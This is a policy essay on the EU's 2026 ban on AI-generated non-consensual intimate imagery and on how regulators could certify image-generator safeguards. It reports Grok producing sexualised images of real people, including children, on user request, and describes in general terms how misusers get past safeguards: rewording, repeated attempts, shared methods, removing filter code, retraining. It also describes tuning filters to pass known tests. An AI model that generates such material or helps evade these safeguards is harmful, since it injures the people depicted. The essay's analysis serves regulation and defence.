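# How regulators could define and certify an effective safeguard in generative AI

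## The legal exemption for systems with adequate safeguards

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, has been in force since August 2024. Article 5 of the Act lists the practices it bans. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended Article 5 to also ban AI systems that generate realistic intimate material of a real person without their consent, and AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Both bans have applied since 2 December 2026.

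Without this exemption, a ban of this sort would cover many ordinary image generators, since a program that can draw people and clothing can often draw people without clothing. The legislators therefore allowed companies to keep selling a system that could produce such pictures, provided it has "reasonable and adequate" safeguards against that use. A safeguard here means any technical or organisational measure that stops a generative AI system from producing prohibited output, such as cleaning the training data, filtering finished images or acting on complaints. Whether a product may be sold in the EU can therefore depend on whether its safeguards are good enough, and the company, an outside assessor, an authority or ultimately a court has to be able to judge that.

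### The Grok episode

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Users of the social network X can ask its public account questions or ask it to alter a photograph. After xAI added image editing in December 2025, users began asking Grok to undress people in photographs, put them in bikinis or place them in sexual poses, and Grok posted the results in public. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026), a paper by researchers at Delft University of Technology, explains that earlier "nudifier" apps required users to find a special tool, upload a photograph, generate the picture in private and then publish it separately, whereas on X all of this happened in one public reply.

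Press reports usually repeat the estimate that Grok produced three million sexualised images in 11 days, which comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit that studies online abuse. According to The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026), the Center drew a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok produced between 29 December and 8 January. An OpenAI model scored each image for sexual content and apparent age, and the researchers checked by hand those it flagged as showing a child. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, 12,995 of the 20,000 images (65%) were sexualised. The Center also found 101 sexualised images of children. Scaled up to all 4.6 million images, these counts give about three million sexualised images, including some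 23,000 of children.

Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) estimated a lower number in the New York Times article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*. They found that Grok posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, or 41% of the 4.4 million images it posted in that time. They ran two AI models over 525,000 of the images, one to find women and one to judge whether the picture was sexual, and then reviewed a selection by hand. Grok had posted only 311,762 images of any kind in the preceding nine days.

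The two estimates are closer than they look, because the Center included men and children, covered two more days, and counted any picture of a person in underwear or swimwear as sexual. That definition matters much more than sampling error, which with 20,000 images shifts the 65% by less than one percentage point either way. The newspaper's figure is safer for describing scale because the reporters meant it as a conservative minimum. But neither team measured consent or used the EU's later standard, which covers exposed intimate parts or sexually explicit activity but not ordinary bikini pictures. The number of images the new ban would have covered is unknown, but presumably well below three million.

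X restricted Grok's image generation to paying users on 8 or 9 January (sources differ), which sharply reduced the volume. On 14 January it announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, according to Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research*. Conger and colleagues then found that Grok on X ignored most requests for bikinis but still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. The restrictions did not apply to Grok's own app and website.

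The Delft study is the best evidence of what still got through the restrictions. Between 19 February and 27 March 2026, Fontana and colleagues collected about two million public Grok conversations and could analyse 50,041 in which Grok had generated an image. An open-source AI model flagged 2,643 of these as cases where a user had asked for intimate imagery of a real person and Grok had complied. A human annotator confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the conversations analysed. In 57 of them the user claimed to be the person in the picture; excluding those gives 2.94%. The researchers could not establish consent in any individual case, and their definition of intimate imagery, like the Center's, is broader than the law's, including bunny suits and micro-bikinis as well as nudity. Their 3% is not directly comparable with the Center's 65% for January, because they counted conversations rather than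 images and required an explicit request. The restrictions probably still cut the rate a good deal, but cases recurred throughout the five weeks.

### From scandal to ban

Authorities in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States began investigations, and in late January the European Commission opened one into X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. That law works mainly after the fact. According to Heinz and Batista Cabanas's *How the EU plans to ban non-consensual ‘nudifier apps’*, a platform has to remove illegal deepfakes once it knows of them. At the time, the AI Act only required companies and users to disclose that content was synthetic. A 2024 directive on violence against women gave legal protection against sexual deepfakes but did not target the apps that make them. So no EU law was aimed at keeping the tool itself off the market. Michael McNamara,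 one of the two members who steered the bill through the European Parliament, told Heinz and Batista Cabanas that legislators had seen a "lacuna" and a chance to fill it with a pending bill.

Spain proposed adding a ban to the Digital Omnibus on AI, a bill the European Commission had put forward in November 2025 to simplify the AI Act and postpone parts of it. *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), a working document from the Council of the European Union, where member states negotiate, records other governments' reactions. Belgium, Ireland and Slovenia supported the aim of the ban, though Ireland asked for careful drafting to avoid unintended consequences. Finland did not want any new prohibitions in the bill, because they could delay it.

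European Digital Rights (EDRi), a digital rights network, objected in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that legislators had rushed the bans and used the wrong process, since Article 112 of the AI Act already provided one for reviewing the list of prohibited practices. The objection has some merit. The ban went from a Spanish proposal to a signed law in roughly half a year, as part of a bill about other things, which left little time to work out how to measure a safeguard.

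### What Article 5 now prohibits

The ban on intimate material in Article 5(1)(ba) covers realistic images, video, audio and similar material that show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or show that person engaged in sexually explicit activity, unless the person explicitly consented to the material's creation. The recitals, the numbered explanations at the head of an EU law, define intimate parts as the genitals, pubic area and anus, exposed buttocks, and exposed female breasts, nipples or areolae. They do not count cartoonish or physically impossible bodies as realistic. They also exclude partial nudity and clothes try-on apps from the ban if no intimate parts are exposed. Under paragraph 1b, a system may edit an existing intimate picture, for instance by brightening it or changing the background, as long as the edit does not increase the exposure or alter the sexual activity shown.

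Article 5(1)(bb) covers child sexual abuse material, as defined in a 2011 directive. It applies regardless of consent, and the only exception is for cases where national law recognises a "without right" defence, such as for police work. Recital 13 adds red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system produce what its safeguards should prevent.

Paragraph 1a then specifies who is liable. A provider, meaning whoever places a system on the market or puts it into service, can break the ban in two ways.

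One limit on the exemption is the system's intended purpose. An app offered for undressing people in photographs without their consent is illegal, even if the product has filters elsewhere. A tool for making consensual intimate images may be legal, but under recital 12 its provider should include a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person depicted.

The other route concerns systems built for something else, such as a general image editor or a chatbot like Grok. The provider of such a system breaks the ban only if all three of the following conditions hold. First, the prohibited output must be a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of the system's design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functions. Second, a user must be able to obtain it without significant technical modification. Third, the system must lack reasonable and adequate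 safeguards "to reliably prevent" that output, taking into account foreseeable misuse, and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

Strictly speaking, the lack of adequate safeguards is part of what makes a system illegal, and providers do not apply for an exemption. On that reading, an authority that wants to fine a provider would have to show that its safeguards are inadequate. But under recital 12, adequate measures should also work "demonstrably", so the provider would have to produce some of the evidence.

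The rule for deployers, who use a system under their own authority, is narrower. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of generating or manipulating the prohibited material, which includes bypassing a lawful system's safeguards to do so. A deployer who generates such an image by accident does not break the ban. Nor does one who uses a badly protected system for lawful work, since only the provider is responsible for the quality of the safeguards.

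Fines run up to €35 million or, for a company, up to 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*. National authorities enforce the ban together with the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for AI. The AI Office alone supervises a system if the same company or group of companies developed both the system and its underlying general-purpose model, or if the system is integrated into one of the very largest platforms or search engines. Most well-known chatbots, including Grok, will come under its sole supervision for one of these reasons.

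### From "effective" to "reasonable and adequate"

The wording of the exemption changed during the legislative process. Parliament adopted its negotiating position on 26 March 2026, by 569 votes to 45. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, a press release from that day, described an exemption for systems with "effective safety measures preventing users from creating such images". The official summary, the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, used "effective safeguards". Negotiators for Parliament and Council reached a provisional deal on 7 May, which the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) reported as a ban on placing systems on the market without "reasonable safety measures". When Parliament gave its final approval, by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions, its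 press release, *AI Act*, referred to "adequate technical safeguards". The Council adopted the text on 29 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* (2026), and the published law uses both "reasonable" and "adequate".

On its face, the change from "effective" in the March press release to "reasonable" and "adequate" in the final wording replaces a required result with a standard of conduct. A safety measure is effective if it works, regardless of its cost or the provider's effort. It is reasonable if it can fairly be expected of the provider for that system, and adequate if it does enough. A provider whose system still lets some prohibited images through could therefore meet the final wording, but not a strict reading of the press release.

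The legal text may have changed less than that. *MEPs adopt joint position on proposed Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by lawyers at Covington for the firm's Inside Privacy blog, compares the Council's draft of 13 March with the text that Parliament's committees adopted on 18 March, a week before the full vote. It reports that both drafts already limited the ban to systems without adequate safeguards to "reliably prevent" the output. "Effective" may therefore have been a press officer's shorthand for a test that was never absolute. The final law keeps the phrase "reliably prevent", which sets a requirement about results. Providers have to take only reasonable and adequate measures, but the measures must be of a kind that reliably works. Recital 12 also combines the two requirements. It treats measures as adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently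 reduce" the likelihood of prohibited output, so measures can be adequate even if some prohibited output gets through.

The legislators had a constitutional reason to choose softer wording. The ban restricts freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business, which the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects, so they had to defend it as proportionate. In recital 14, they give the limit to "reasonable and adequate" measures as one reason it is. A duty to prevent every prohibited image would have been much harder to defend, since a provider could perhaps meet it only by withdrawing the product.

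The final text also requires providers to correct misuse once people have observed or reported it, a duty that the March press release and summary leave out. Adequacy therefore depends partly on what the provider does after release. During the final debate McNamara called the result "an outright ban on AI nudification apps". That is accurate for apps whose purpose is to undress people without their consent, but a general image generator is banned only if it lacks adequate safeguards.

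### The safeguards in recital 12

Recital 12 gives eight examples of measures a provider might use. The European Union did not define them, so the explanations here follow common usage among developers.

- Data cleaning removes unwanted material, such as sexual images, from the training data before the model learns from it.
- Refusal training shows the model many examples of prohibited requests paired with a refusal, until it declines similar requests by itself.
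- Safe prompt design and output controls consist of standing instructions that the provider attaches to every user request, together with limits on what the system can return.
- Runtime prompt guardrails check each request as it arrives and block it before the model starts to generate anything.
- Content classification and filtering put the finished image or recording through a second program, which withholds whatever it labels as prohibited.
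- Usage restrictions limit who may use a function and for what, for example through terms of use or by closing image editing to anonymous accounts.
- Abuse detection looks across an account's activity for signs of misuse, such as a run of blocked requests, so that the provider can suspend the account.
- Notice and action gives victims and other people a way to report an image, and commits the provider to dealing with the report.

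The listed measures are examples of what a provider's safeguards "could include", and the safeguards have to be reasonable for the specific system. A provider might therefore pass with four of the eight measures if it implements them well, or fail with all eight if it implements them badly. The measures available also depend on how the provider distributes the system. A provider that runs the system on its own servers can use all of them, but one that releases an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, has little control over measures that operate when the model is used. Recital 12 partly allows for this, because corrective measures need only be reasonable given the system's "release and distribution strategy".

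The Grok data give some indication of how well particular measures work. Closing the feature to non-paying users, a usage restriction, reduced the number of images but did not limit what paying users could request. Abuse detection looks promising. Fontana and colleagues traced their 1,526 confirmed cases to 839 users, and the nine most active accounted for a fifth of all cases, so suspending a few accounts early might have prevented a good part of the abuse. They also recommend safeguards that assess the whole conversation, including its images, because the harm often came from the combination rather than from any one request.

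### Product law and the missing pass mark

EU product law has an established way of turning broad duties into requirements that a laboratory can check. Legislators write only general requirements, for instance that a machine must not endanger its operator. At the Commission's request, European standards organisations then write the technical detail. Once the Commission has cited such a "harmonised standard" in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a product that meets it also meets the legal requirements that the standard covers. This is called a presumption of conformity. Before a product is sold, a conformity assessment must show that it meets the law. The maker often carries this out itself, but for some products a notified body must do it, which is an independent organisation designated by a member state. Market surveillance authorities then check products on the market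 and can restrict a product, withdraw it or fine the company.

The AI Act applies this whole sequence to "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, border control or medical devices. Article 5 has only the last stage, the authorities and their fines. The conformity assessments and the standards that the European Commission is to request under the amending regulation concern the high-risk rules. How far a standard could still help a provider under Article 5 is a separate legal question. The legislators postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028, in part because the standards were late, but let the ban on intimate material apply from 2 December 2026 without providing for any standard. On that day the Commission published draft guidelines on the ban, which are open for comment until 8 January 2027.

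The regulation therefore gives providers no test to run, no maximum failure rate and no certificate to apply for if they want to know whether an image generator is lawful. Grok would have been a hard case in the spring of 2026. xAI and X had tightened its safeguards after public complaints, but about three in every hundred public image conversations still ended in what the Delft researchers classed as intimate imagery of a real person. If the ban had applied then, the company could have argued that it had "sufficiently reduced" the likelihood of such images, and a victim's lawyer could have replied that safeguards that fail so regularly do not "reliably prevent" them. The text of Article 5 does not settle who would be right.

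## Defining the failure and the misuse a safeguard must withstand

A pass mark is the measured result a safeguard must reach to count as adequate. Setting one requires first defining which outputs are failures and which users the safeguard must withstand.

Suppose a company runs an image-editing service on its own servers. Users upload photographs and describe the changes they want. The service handles 10 million edits a day, which would make it about twenty times as busy as Grok was on X at the height of the scandal. If one request in 1,000 asks for material that Article 5 prohibits, the service receives 10,000 prohibited requests and 9,990,000 lawful ones a day. The daily volume and the share of prohibited requests are assumptions, set at round numbers.

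### Which outputs count

The ban on intimate material covers only outputs that are realistic, show an identifiable person, show intimate parts or sexually explicit activity, and lack that person's consent. Each condition becomes less clear when a grader, the person or program that decides whether a test output is prohibited, has to apply it to a particular picture.

Under Recital 12 of the European Union's amending regulation, realism concerns the person's face, voice or body. The setting can be absurd, and the body need not match the person's real one. A convincing nude of a politician riding a dragon would therefore count, as would a nude whose body the software had invented. Such software always invents the parts of the body that a photograph does not show. The recital excludes cartoonish and impossible bodies but does not otherwise define the boundary between stylised and realistic, so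 graders will need agreed examples.

The ban does not cover ordinary swimwear, but thong bikinis are a borderline case because they expose the buttocks, which are on the list of intimate parts. A provider may well decide to block ordinary bikini pictures too, but a certificate of compliance with Article 5 should count only prohibited pictures as failures. Otherwise, the failure rate will mix unlawful pictures with merely objectionable ones, as the published figures on Grok do.

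Whether a person in an image is identifiable depends on who is looking. A friend may recognise someone by a tattoo or a bedroom wall that means nothing to a grader. For an editing service, the safe assumption is that anyone in an uploaded photograph is identifiable to somebody. Text-only generators present harder cases, such as a description that happens to fit a real person.

The grader of an editing service also has to see the original picture. Brightening an existing nude is lawful and editing out a person's towel is not, but the two finished images could look much the same, so a program that classifies only the finished image cannot tell them apart.

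It makes sense to count a failure only when prohibited output reaches the user. A model may generate a prohibited picture that an output filter then withholds. Read literally, the system has still generated it, but recital 12 lists content filtering among the measures that can make a system lawful. That would make little sense if a withheld picture counted as a failure.

Child sexual abuse material needs a separate definition. Consent is irrelevant, and the material can be wholly synthetic, so there may be no real person to identify. The difficulty is judging how old the person depicted appears to be. A combined failure rate for both bans could hide the fact that a safeguard worked well for adults and badly for children, so a certificate should give a separate rate for each.

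### How a machine can know about consent

The law requires the person depicted to give consent that is freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit, and that covers the particular generation or manipulation. Someone who agreed to pose for a nude photograph has not agreed to an AI edit of it. The image file does not show whether such consent exists.

Asking the user is cheap and nearly worthless, because a man who wants to undress his former partner will tick the box.

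A service could instead ask the person depicted for consent, for example by having them log in, match a live selfie to the photograph and approve the edit. *Addition to the AI Act* (Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann, 2026), a policy brief for the human rights organisation AlgorithmWatch, calls for image-editing apps to obtain consent whenever they create content showing a real person, except for art and satire. In the running example, the service would have to track down everyone in the background of millions of holiday photos to catch 10,000 bad requests. *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain* (Seck and Maier, 2026) adds that consent checks carry privacy risks, particularly for vulnerable groups such as sex workers, who may have good reason not to give an image company their identity documents.

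Recital 12 is less demanding, since only systems intended to make intimate material are expected to have proof of consent. A general editing service can avoid having to determine consent by refusing all realistic intimate pictures of identifiable people. Because testers write the test requests, they can stipulate that nobody depicted has consented and count every realistic intimate picture as a failure.

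This policy turns away people who want to edit nude pictures of themselves, and it blocks medical uses that the recital expressly allows. Those refusals should count toward the false refusal rate, the share of lawful requests that the safeguards wrongly block. They seem acceptable for a general editing service, but a hospital would need a different product.

### Attempts, users, images and victims

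If the safeguards in the running example stop 99% of prohibited requests, 100 a day get through. That is a failure rate of 1% of prohibited requests, or 0.001% of all edits. The second rate would fall if the company attracted more lawful customers, even if the safeguards stayed the same. The attack success rate, the share of test attempts that produce prohibited output, avoids this problem by leaving out lawful requests. The Delft figure of 3% is not an attack success rate, because the researchers divided by all the image conversations they could analyse and did not count the requests that Grok refused.

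A safeguard looks much worse when failures are counted by user rather than by attempt. If each attempt has a probability *p* of success and attempts are independent, a user who tries *n* times succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 1%, that is about 5% after five tries, 18% after twenty and 63% after a hundred. Real attempts are not independent. A filter that recognises a particular photograph may block it every time, so persistence succeeds less often than the formula predicts, but users also learn from each refusal. A rate per attempt is therefore a poor measure of what a determined person can achieve unless the number of attempts is also reported.

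One request may return several pictures. A safeguard that blocks three out of four has still failed to protect the person shown in the fourth, so the whole request should count as a failure if any prohibited picture gets through. A video should likewise count as a failure if even one prohibited frame gets through.

The number of victims is the closest measure of the harm. A hundred prohibited images could show one woman or a hundred different women, and a rate per attempt doesn't distinguish the two cases. But a provider could count victims only by matching faces across users' requests, which would require a large face recognition system and threaten the privacy the safeguard is meant to protect. Counting victims is therefore better suited to following up complaints than to testing before release.

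Counting failures by attempt fits the legal text fairly well. Article 5 requires the prohibited output to be "reproducible", which suggests that a one-off result is not enough, and recital 12 refers to reducing the "likelihood" of prohibited output. A certificate could therefore measure failures per attempt and also report the share of test users who succeed within a fixed number of tries.

A workable definition for the running example would be that the service fails if, in answer to one request, it returns any realistic output that exposes an identifiable person's intimate parts more than the original did, or that adds or alters sexually explicit activity, without that person's consent to the edit. Providers should publish such definitions with their results. Seck and Maier wanted the law to require explanations of safeguards that outside technologists could test and verify, and outsiders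 can hardly verify a failure rate without knowing what the company counted as a failure.

### The two limits on misuse in the AI Act

Article 3 of the AI Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside a system's intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. A user's malice does not excuse the provider, because malicious behaviour can be foreseeable. After the Grok episode, no provider of an image editor can plausibly claim that it did not expect people to ask the tool to undress others. Forbidding this in the terms of use is not enough. Recital 12 requires providers to take account of "known" misuse as well as foreseeable misuse, and of foreseeable circumvention of the safeguards.

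The other limit is the phrase "without significant technical modification". It is a condition of the ban in Article 5, and in recital 12 it limits the kinds of circumvention that safeguards have to withstand. The regulation does not define it in either place.

A user who rewords a request or uploads a different photograph clearly hasn't modified anything, while someone who retrains the model on thousands of new images clearly has. The dispute will be about cases such as a downloadable program whose output filter a user can disable by deleting one line of code. The deletion is a trivial change to the code but has a decisive effect on safety, so the provider remains responsible if "significant" refers to the size of the change, but not if it refers to the effect on safety.

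The first reading seems better. It fits the word "technical", and the second would reward a provider for shipping a filter that anyone can remove. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann would place liability on a third party who removes protections while building a new application. That is fair where the third party has done real engineering work, but less so where the original provider let anyone turn the protections off. They also argue that systems which users can bypass only with "considerable effort" should remain legal, because nobody can rule out circumvention entirely. Effort is probably the right thing to measure, and regulators of industrial machinery have long measured it.

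### Defeated guards in machinery law

Factory workers regularly unscrew, bridge or tape over the devices that keep their hands away from moving parts. ISO 12100, the basic international standard on machine safety, treats this as foreseeable misuse. *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006), a study of defeated guards in German metalworking firms, quotes the standard's definition: use that the designer did not intend, but which can result from readily predictable human behaviour. The European Union's current machinery law, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), keeps the reference to predictable behaviour but defines misuse by the instructions for use instead of the designer's intention.

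Under that law, a manufacturer must design a machine to prevent abnormal use that would create a risk. Guards must "not be easy to by-pass", but they need not be impossible to defeat. Fixed guards must be removable only with tools. The control system must also withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties, though a recital limits manufacturers' duties here to proportionate measures.

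"Easy" is still vague, but a technical standard makes it more precise. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (ISO 14119, 2024) covers interlocks, which stop a machine from running while its guard is open. It defines defeat as a reasonably foreseeable action, "either manually or by using readily available objects", that disables or bypasses the interlock. According to its notes, these objects include screws, needles and pieces of sheet metal; everyday things such as coins, keys, adhesive tape, string and wire; uncontrolled spare keys; and common tools such as screwdrivers and pliers. The standard sets out measures to minimise the possibility of this kind of defeat but does not claim that they eliminate it.

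A test engineer can lay these objects out on a bench but can't do the same with "readily predictable human behaviour". The list has also grown. According to Apfeld and colleagues, an earlier European standard included only the tools that the machine's intended use required, and a 2005 draft amendment added any readily available tool.

ISO 14119 also addresses people's motivation to defeat the guard. Its clause "Design to minimize the motivation to defeat" covers the design of the system first, then additional measures that make defeat harder. An annex explains how to consider this motivation in a risk assessment.

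The German research shows why motive deserves this attention. Apfeld and colleagues collected 940 questionnaires, about two thirds of them from inspectors and safety specialists. On average, respondents estimated that just under 37% of protective devices were out of action, permanently or some of the time. This is an informed estimate and not a count, and the companies' own safety specialists put the share lower, at just under a third. The main reason respondents gave was time, with faster work, pressure to perform and higher output making up 43% of the answers.

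The team also gathered detailed reports on 202 cases in which inspectors had found a defeated device or workers had pointed one out. The DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, publishes the full results. About three quarters of the defeats had required nothing as laborious as making or buying a special tool or key, and the average defeat took 12 minutes. Many guards blocked the worker's view or slowed the job. Where workers had defeated a guard to run a machine automatically or set it up, some 30 to 40% of the machines offered no safe way to do that work with the guard in place. The researchers acknowledge that the sample probably contains too many defeats that are easy to see, so subtler ones may take longer than 12 minutes on average.

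A newer survey, the DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, gathered 839 responses between 2020 and 2022. Respondents estimated that workers defeat safeguards on 27.2% of machines, and on 39.6% in wood and metal processing. These figures are not directly comparable with the older study's 37%, because that study counted protective devices in metalworking and the newer one counts machines across many industries. About 45% of respondents reported that workers frequently or permanently defeat movable guards, but only 15% reported this of devices such as light barriers, which get in the way less.

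A machine operator who defeats a guard wants to finish a job, so a better guard can remove the motive. Someone who wants a nude picture of a classmate wants the prohibited output itself, and making the image editor more convenient won't change that. Convenience can, however, reduce lawful users' motive to get around the filter. If the service in the running example wrongly refused one lawful request in 1,000, it would frustrate almost 10,000 customers a day, about as many as the prohibited requests it receives. Some of them would look for ways around the filter and share what they found, and misusers could then use the same methods. This is a conjecture, but it is a reason to test for false refusals as well as failures.

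### Which misusers the certificate covers

The machinery standard describes the means available to a person who defeats a guard, and a certificate for an AI system could do the same for a person who defeats a safeguard. Four broad classes of misuser cover most cases.

| Misuser | Typical behaviour | Covered by the certificate? | Where the line is arguable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual | Asks openly, gives up after a refusal or two | Yes | Hardly anywhere |
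| Persistent | Rewords the request and keeps trying, perhaps from several accounts | Yes, up to a stated number of attempts | How many attempts are foreseeable |
| Skilled | Uses expert knowledge to find a new way past the safeguards | Not while the method is new and needs an expert | When the method becomes public |
| Retrainer | Alters the model itself, or removes safeguards from a copy | No | When the provider or a simple tool does the technical work |

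Casual misusers are the easiest to stop, so any safeguard that fails against them is inadequate. But a test that leaves out persistent misusers would be far too lenient. The few heavy users in the Delft data suggest that persistence is an ordinary part of the problem. The certificate still has to specify a limit, because a test cannot cover unlimited attempts. A reasonable starting point might be an untrained adult with an hour, an ordinary computer, anything they can find through a web search and any consumer AI tool. The hour is arbitrary, though much longer than the 12 minutes in the German study. The AI tool is included because the AI Act's definition of foreseeable misuse covers interaction with other AI systems.

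The boundary around skilled misusers is less stable. An expert may need weeks to find a new way past a safeguard, but a beginner may then copy it in a minute, and Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann note that users discuss such methods in online forums. A published method resembles the uncontrolled spare key in ISO 14119 because using it takes no skill. The certificate should therefore exclude a method only while it is both unknown and difficult to use. Once the method is public, it becomes "known" misuse under recital 12, and the provider has to respond. Providers may object to being answerable for other people's discoveries, but they would only have to take reasonable corrective measures and would not be expected to have predicted the method.

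Retraining is the clearest example of significant technical modification, and regulators could treat it as machinery law treats substantial modifications. Under that law, a change to a machine is substantial if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it and it creates or increases a risk that calls for significant new protective measures. Whoever makes such a change must carry out a new conformity assessment before selling the machine or putting it into service. Similarly, someone who retrains an image model and offers the result to others would be responsible for the new system, and the original certificate would not cover it, which matters most for open-weight models.

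Even so, the exclusion should not cover everything that counts as retraining. Suppose the service in the running example let customers upload twenty photographs of a person so that the model learned to draw that person accurately. Technically the customer would be retraining the model, but only by using a feature the provider had supplied. Article 5 counts "user-facing functionalities" among the things that can make prohibited output foreseeable, so a certificate for that service would have to cover how people use that feature.

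## Choosing between listed measures, state of the art and a measured result

A regulator that has defined the failure and the misuser still has to choose what to demand of the provider. It can prescribe particular measures, require the level of protection that the best available products achieve, set a test result that the product must achieve, or require a documented procedure for managing the risk. Article 5 and its recitals draw on all four, which is one reason "adequate" is hard to define precisely.

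### Lists and procedures

A list of measures is easy to enforce. An inspector can check whether an image editor has an output filter, and a small company knows what it must build before it spends any money. But a measure can be present and still work badly. Köver (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, an article for the German news site netzpolitik.org, reports that OpenAI and Google block requests to show a person naked, but that users can get around the block. If the rules only list measures, a filter that stops 60% of prohibited requests complies just as fully as one that stops 99%.

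Lists also become outdated. The machinery standards' list of tools for defeating a guard had to be widened, and image generation changes much faster than those tools do. A provider that invents a better safeguard gets no credit for it until someone amends the list. Recital 12 avoids this problem because its eight measures are only examples.

Documented procedures suit risks that nobody can test. Under Britain's Bribery Act 2010, a company commits an offence if someone acting for it pays a bribe to win it business, unless the company proves that it had "adequate procedures" to prevent bribery. The government's guidance lists six principles for these procedures, including risk assessment, due diligence and regular review. No test can measure how often a company's agents would pay bribes, so the court examines what the company did to stop them.

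In *Targeted and Ignored*, a policy brief on sexual deepfakes of members of the European Parliament, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) recommend "failure to prevent" liability on the British model for app stores, payment providers, web hosts and domain registrars. That makes sense for a payment provider, which has no image model to test. The maker of an image editor does have one, and a law that required only paperwork would ignore the best evidence available, the results of testing that model. A company can hold its monthly risk meeting, log every complaint and train its moderators while 100 prohibited pictures a day still reach users.

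Procedures are more useful after release, when complaints reveal misuse that tests did not cover. Article 5's duty to correct observed or reported misuse is a procedural requirement, and a legislator can set a deadline for it. Shultz and colleagues point out that new British and American rules require platforms to remove non-consensual intimate images within 48 hours, while EU law sets no fixed deadline.

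### Measured results and the state of the art

A measured result comes closest to what matters to victims, and it leaves providers free to choose how to achieve it. But providers may improve their score without improving the product.

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known example of a product built to cheat a test. European and American law limited the nitrogen oxides that a car could emit in a laboratory test. Volkswagen wrote software that recognised the test and ran the full exhaust controls only during it. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit on the road. The EU later added measurements on public roads to its approval tests.

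A provider of an image editor could cheat less openly, by tuning its filter on a published set of test requests and neglecting similar requests outside the set. This is more a reason to design the test carefully and keep part of it secret than a reason to stop requiring a measured result. But even when providers don't game the test, they have no legal reason to improve once they have passed.

A duty to keep up with the state of the art automatically becomes stricter as products improve, but lawyers have disagreed about whose practice counts. In a 1978 decision on the Kalkar nuclear reactor, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court distinguished three kinds of clause. A clause citing "generally recognised rules of technology" requires only what most practitioners accept, so the law lags behind the best technique. A "state of the art" clause sets the requirement at the leading edge of technical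 development, but draws courts into disputes between engineers. The strictest clause, "state of science and technology", requires whatever precautions current science considers necessary, even if nobody can build them yet.

For image safeguards, the state of the art would therefore be the protection that the best generally available measures achieve, whether or not most providers have adopted them. That protection may still be poor. If the best editor on the market let through 5% of prohibited requests, the service in the running example could match it and still return 500 prohibited results a day.

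Companies can also hold back the state of the art. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required, although they had the technology to do it. Image companies could have a similar effect without any agreement if they keep their failure rates private, because no authority can then tell which of them is best. AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) notes that most large general-purpose systems, such as ChatGPT and Claude, already have safeguards against this kind of content, but an authority can't learn from this which safeguards are good.

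### "Adequate", phrase by phrase

Recital 12 of the European Union's amending regulation combines several of these forms in one sentence. The Court of Justice of the European Union, the final authority on EU law, has long held that recitals are not binding, but courts use them to interpret unclear words in the articles, such as "adequate".

Preventive measures should first be "reasonable for the specific AI system", so an authority could hardly fault the publisher of a downloadable model for not suspending accounts, since its users have none.

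The measures "are considered adequate if" they meet two conditions. The legislators wrote "if", not "only if", so a provider can arguably show adequacy in another way. That matters for a company whose design tests better than everyone else's but might otherwise fail because it is unusual.

One condition is that the measures "align with the state-of-the-art measures". On a narrow reading, a provider aligns if it has the same kinds of safeguards as the leading companies, which would make the state of the art another list of measures. On a broader reading, its safeguards must also work about as well as theirs. The broader reading seems better, because the narrow one would let a provider adopt a measure in name, however poorly it worked. Still, "align" is a loose word, and a provider whose safeguards work slightly less well than the leader's could probably meet the condition.

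A provider that relies on this sentence must also show that its measures "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of prohibited output. If the whole industry's safeguards were poor, a company could not comply just by matching the best of them. It would argue that the ban must be proportionate, and a court would surely hesitate to rule that no lawful image generator existed. But the legislators did accept that some products might have to leave the market, since otherwise they would have required only the state of the art.

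"Demonstrably" requires evidence of a result. A description of how the filter works would not be enough on its own, because it shows only what the provider hopes will happen.

To decide whether safeguards "sufficiently reduce" prohibited output, an authority should ask how likely that output still is with the safeguards in place. Suppose that without safeguards one editor would fulfil 90% of prohibited requests, while a second, with a weaker model, would fulfil only 5%. Both companies add safeguards that lower the figure to 1%. The first has cut its rate by almost 99% and the second by 80%, yet with 10,000 prohibited requests a day, each returns 100 prohibited results. Judging by the percentage cut would favour the company that started with the more dangerous model. It also would not work for data cleaning, because a provider that cleaned its data before training has no model trained on the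 uncleaned data to compare.

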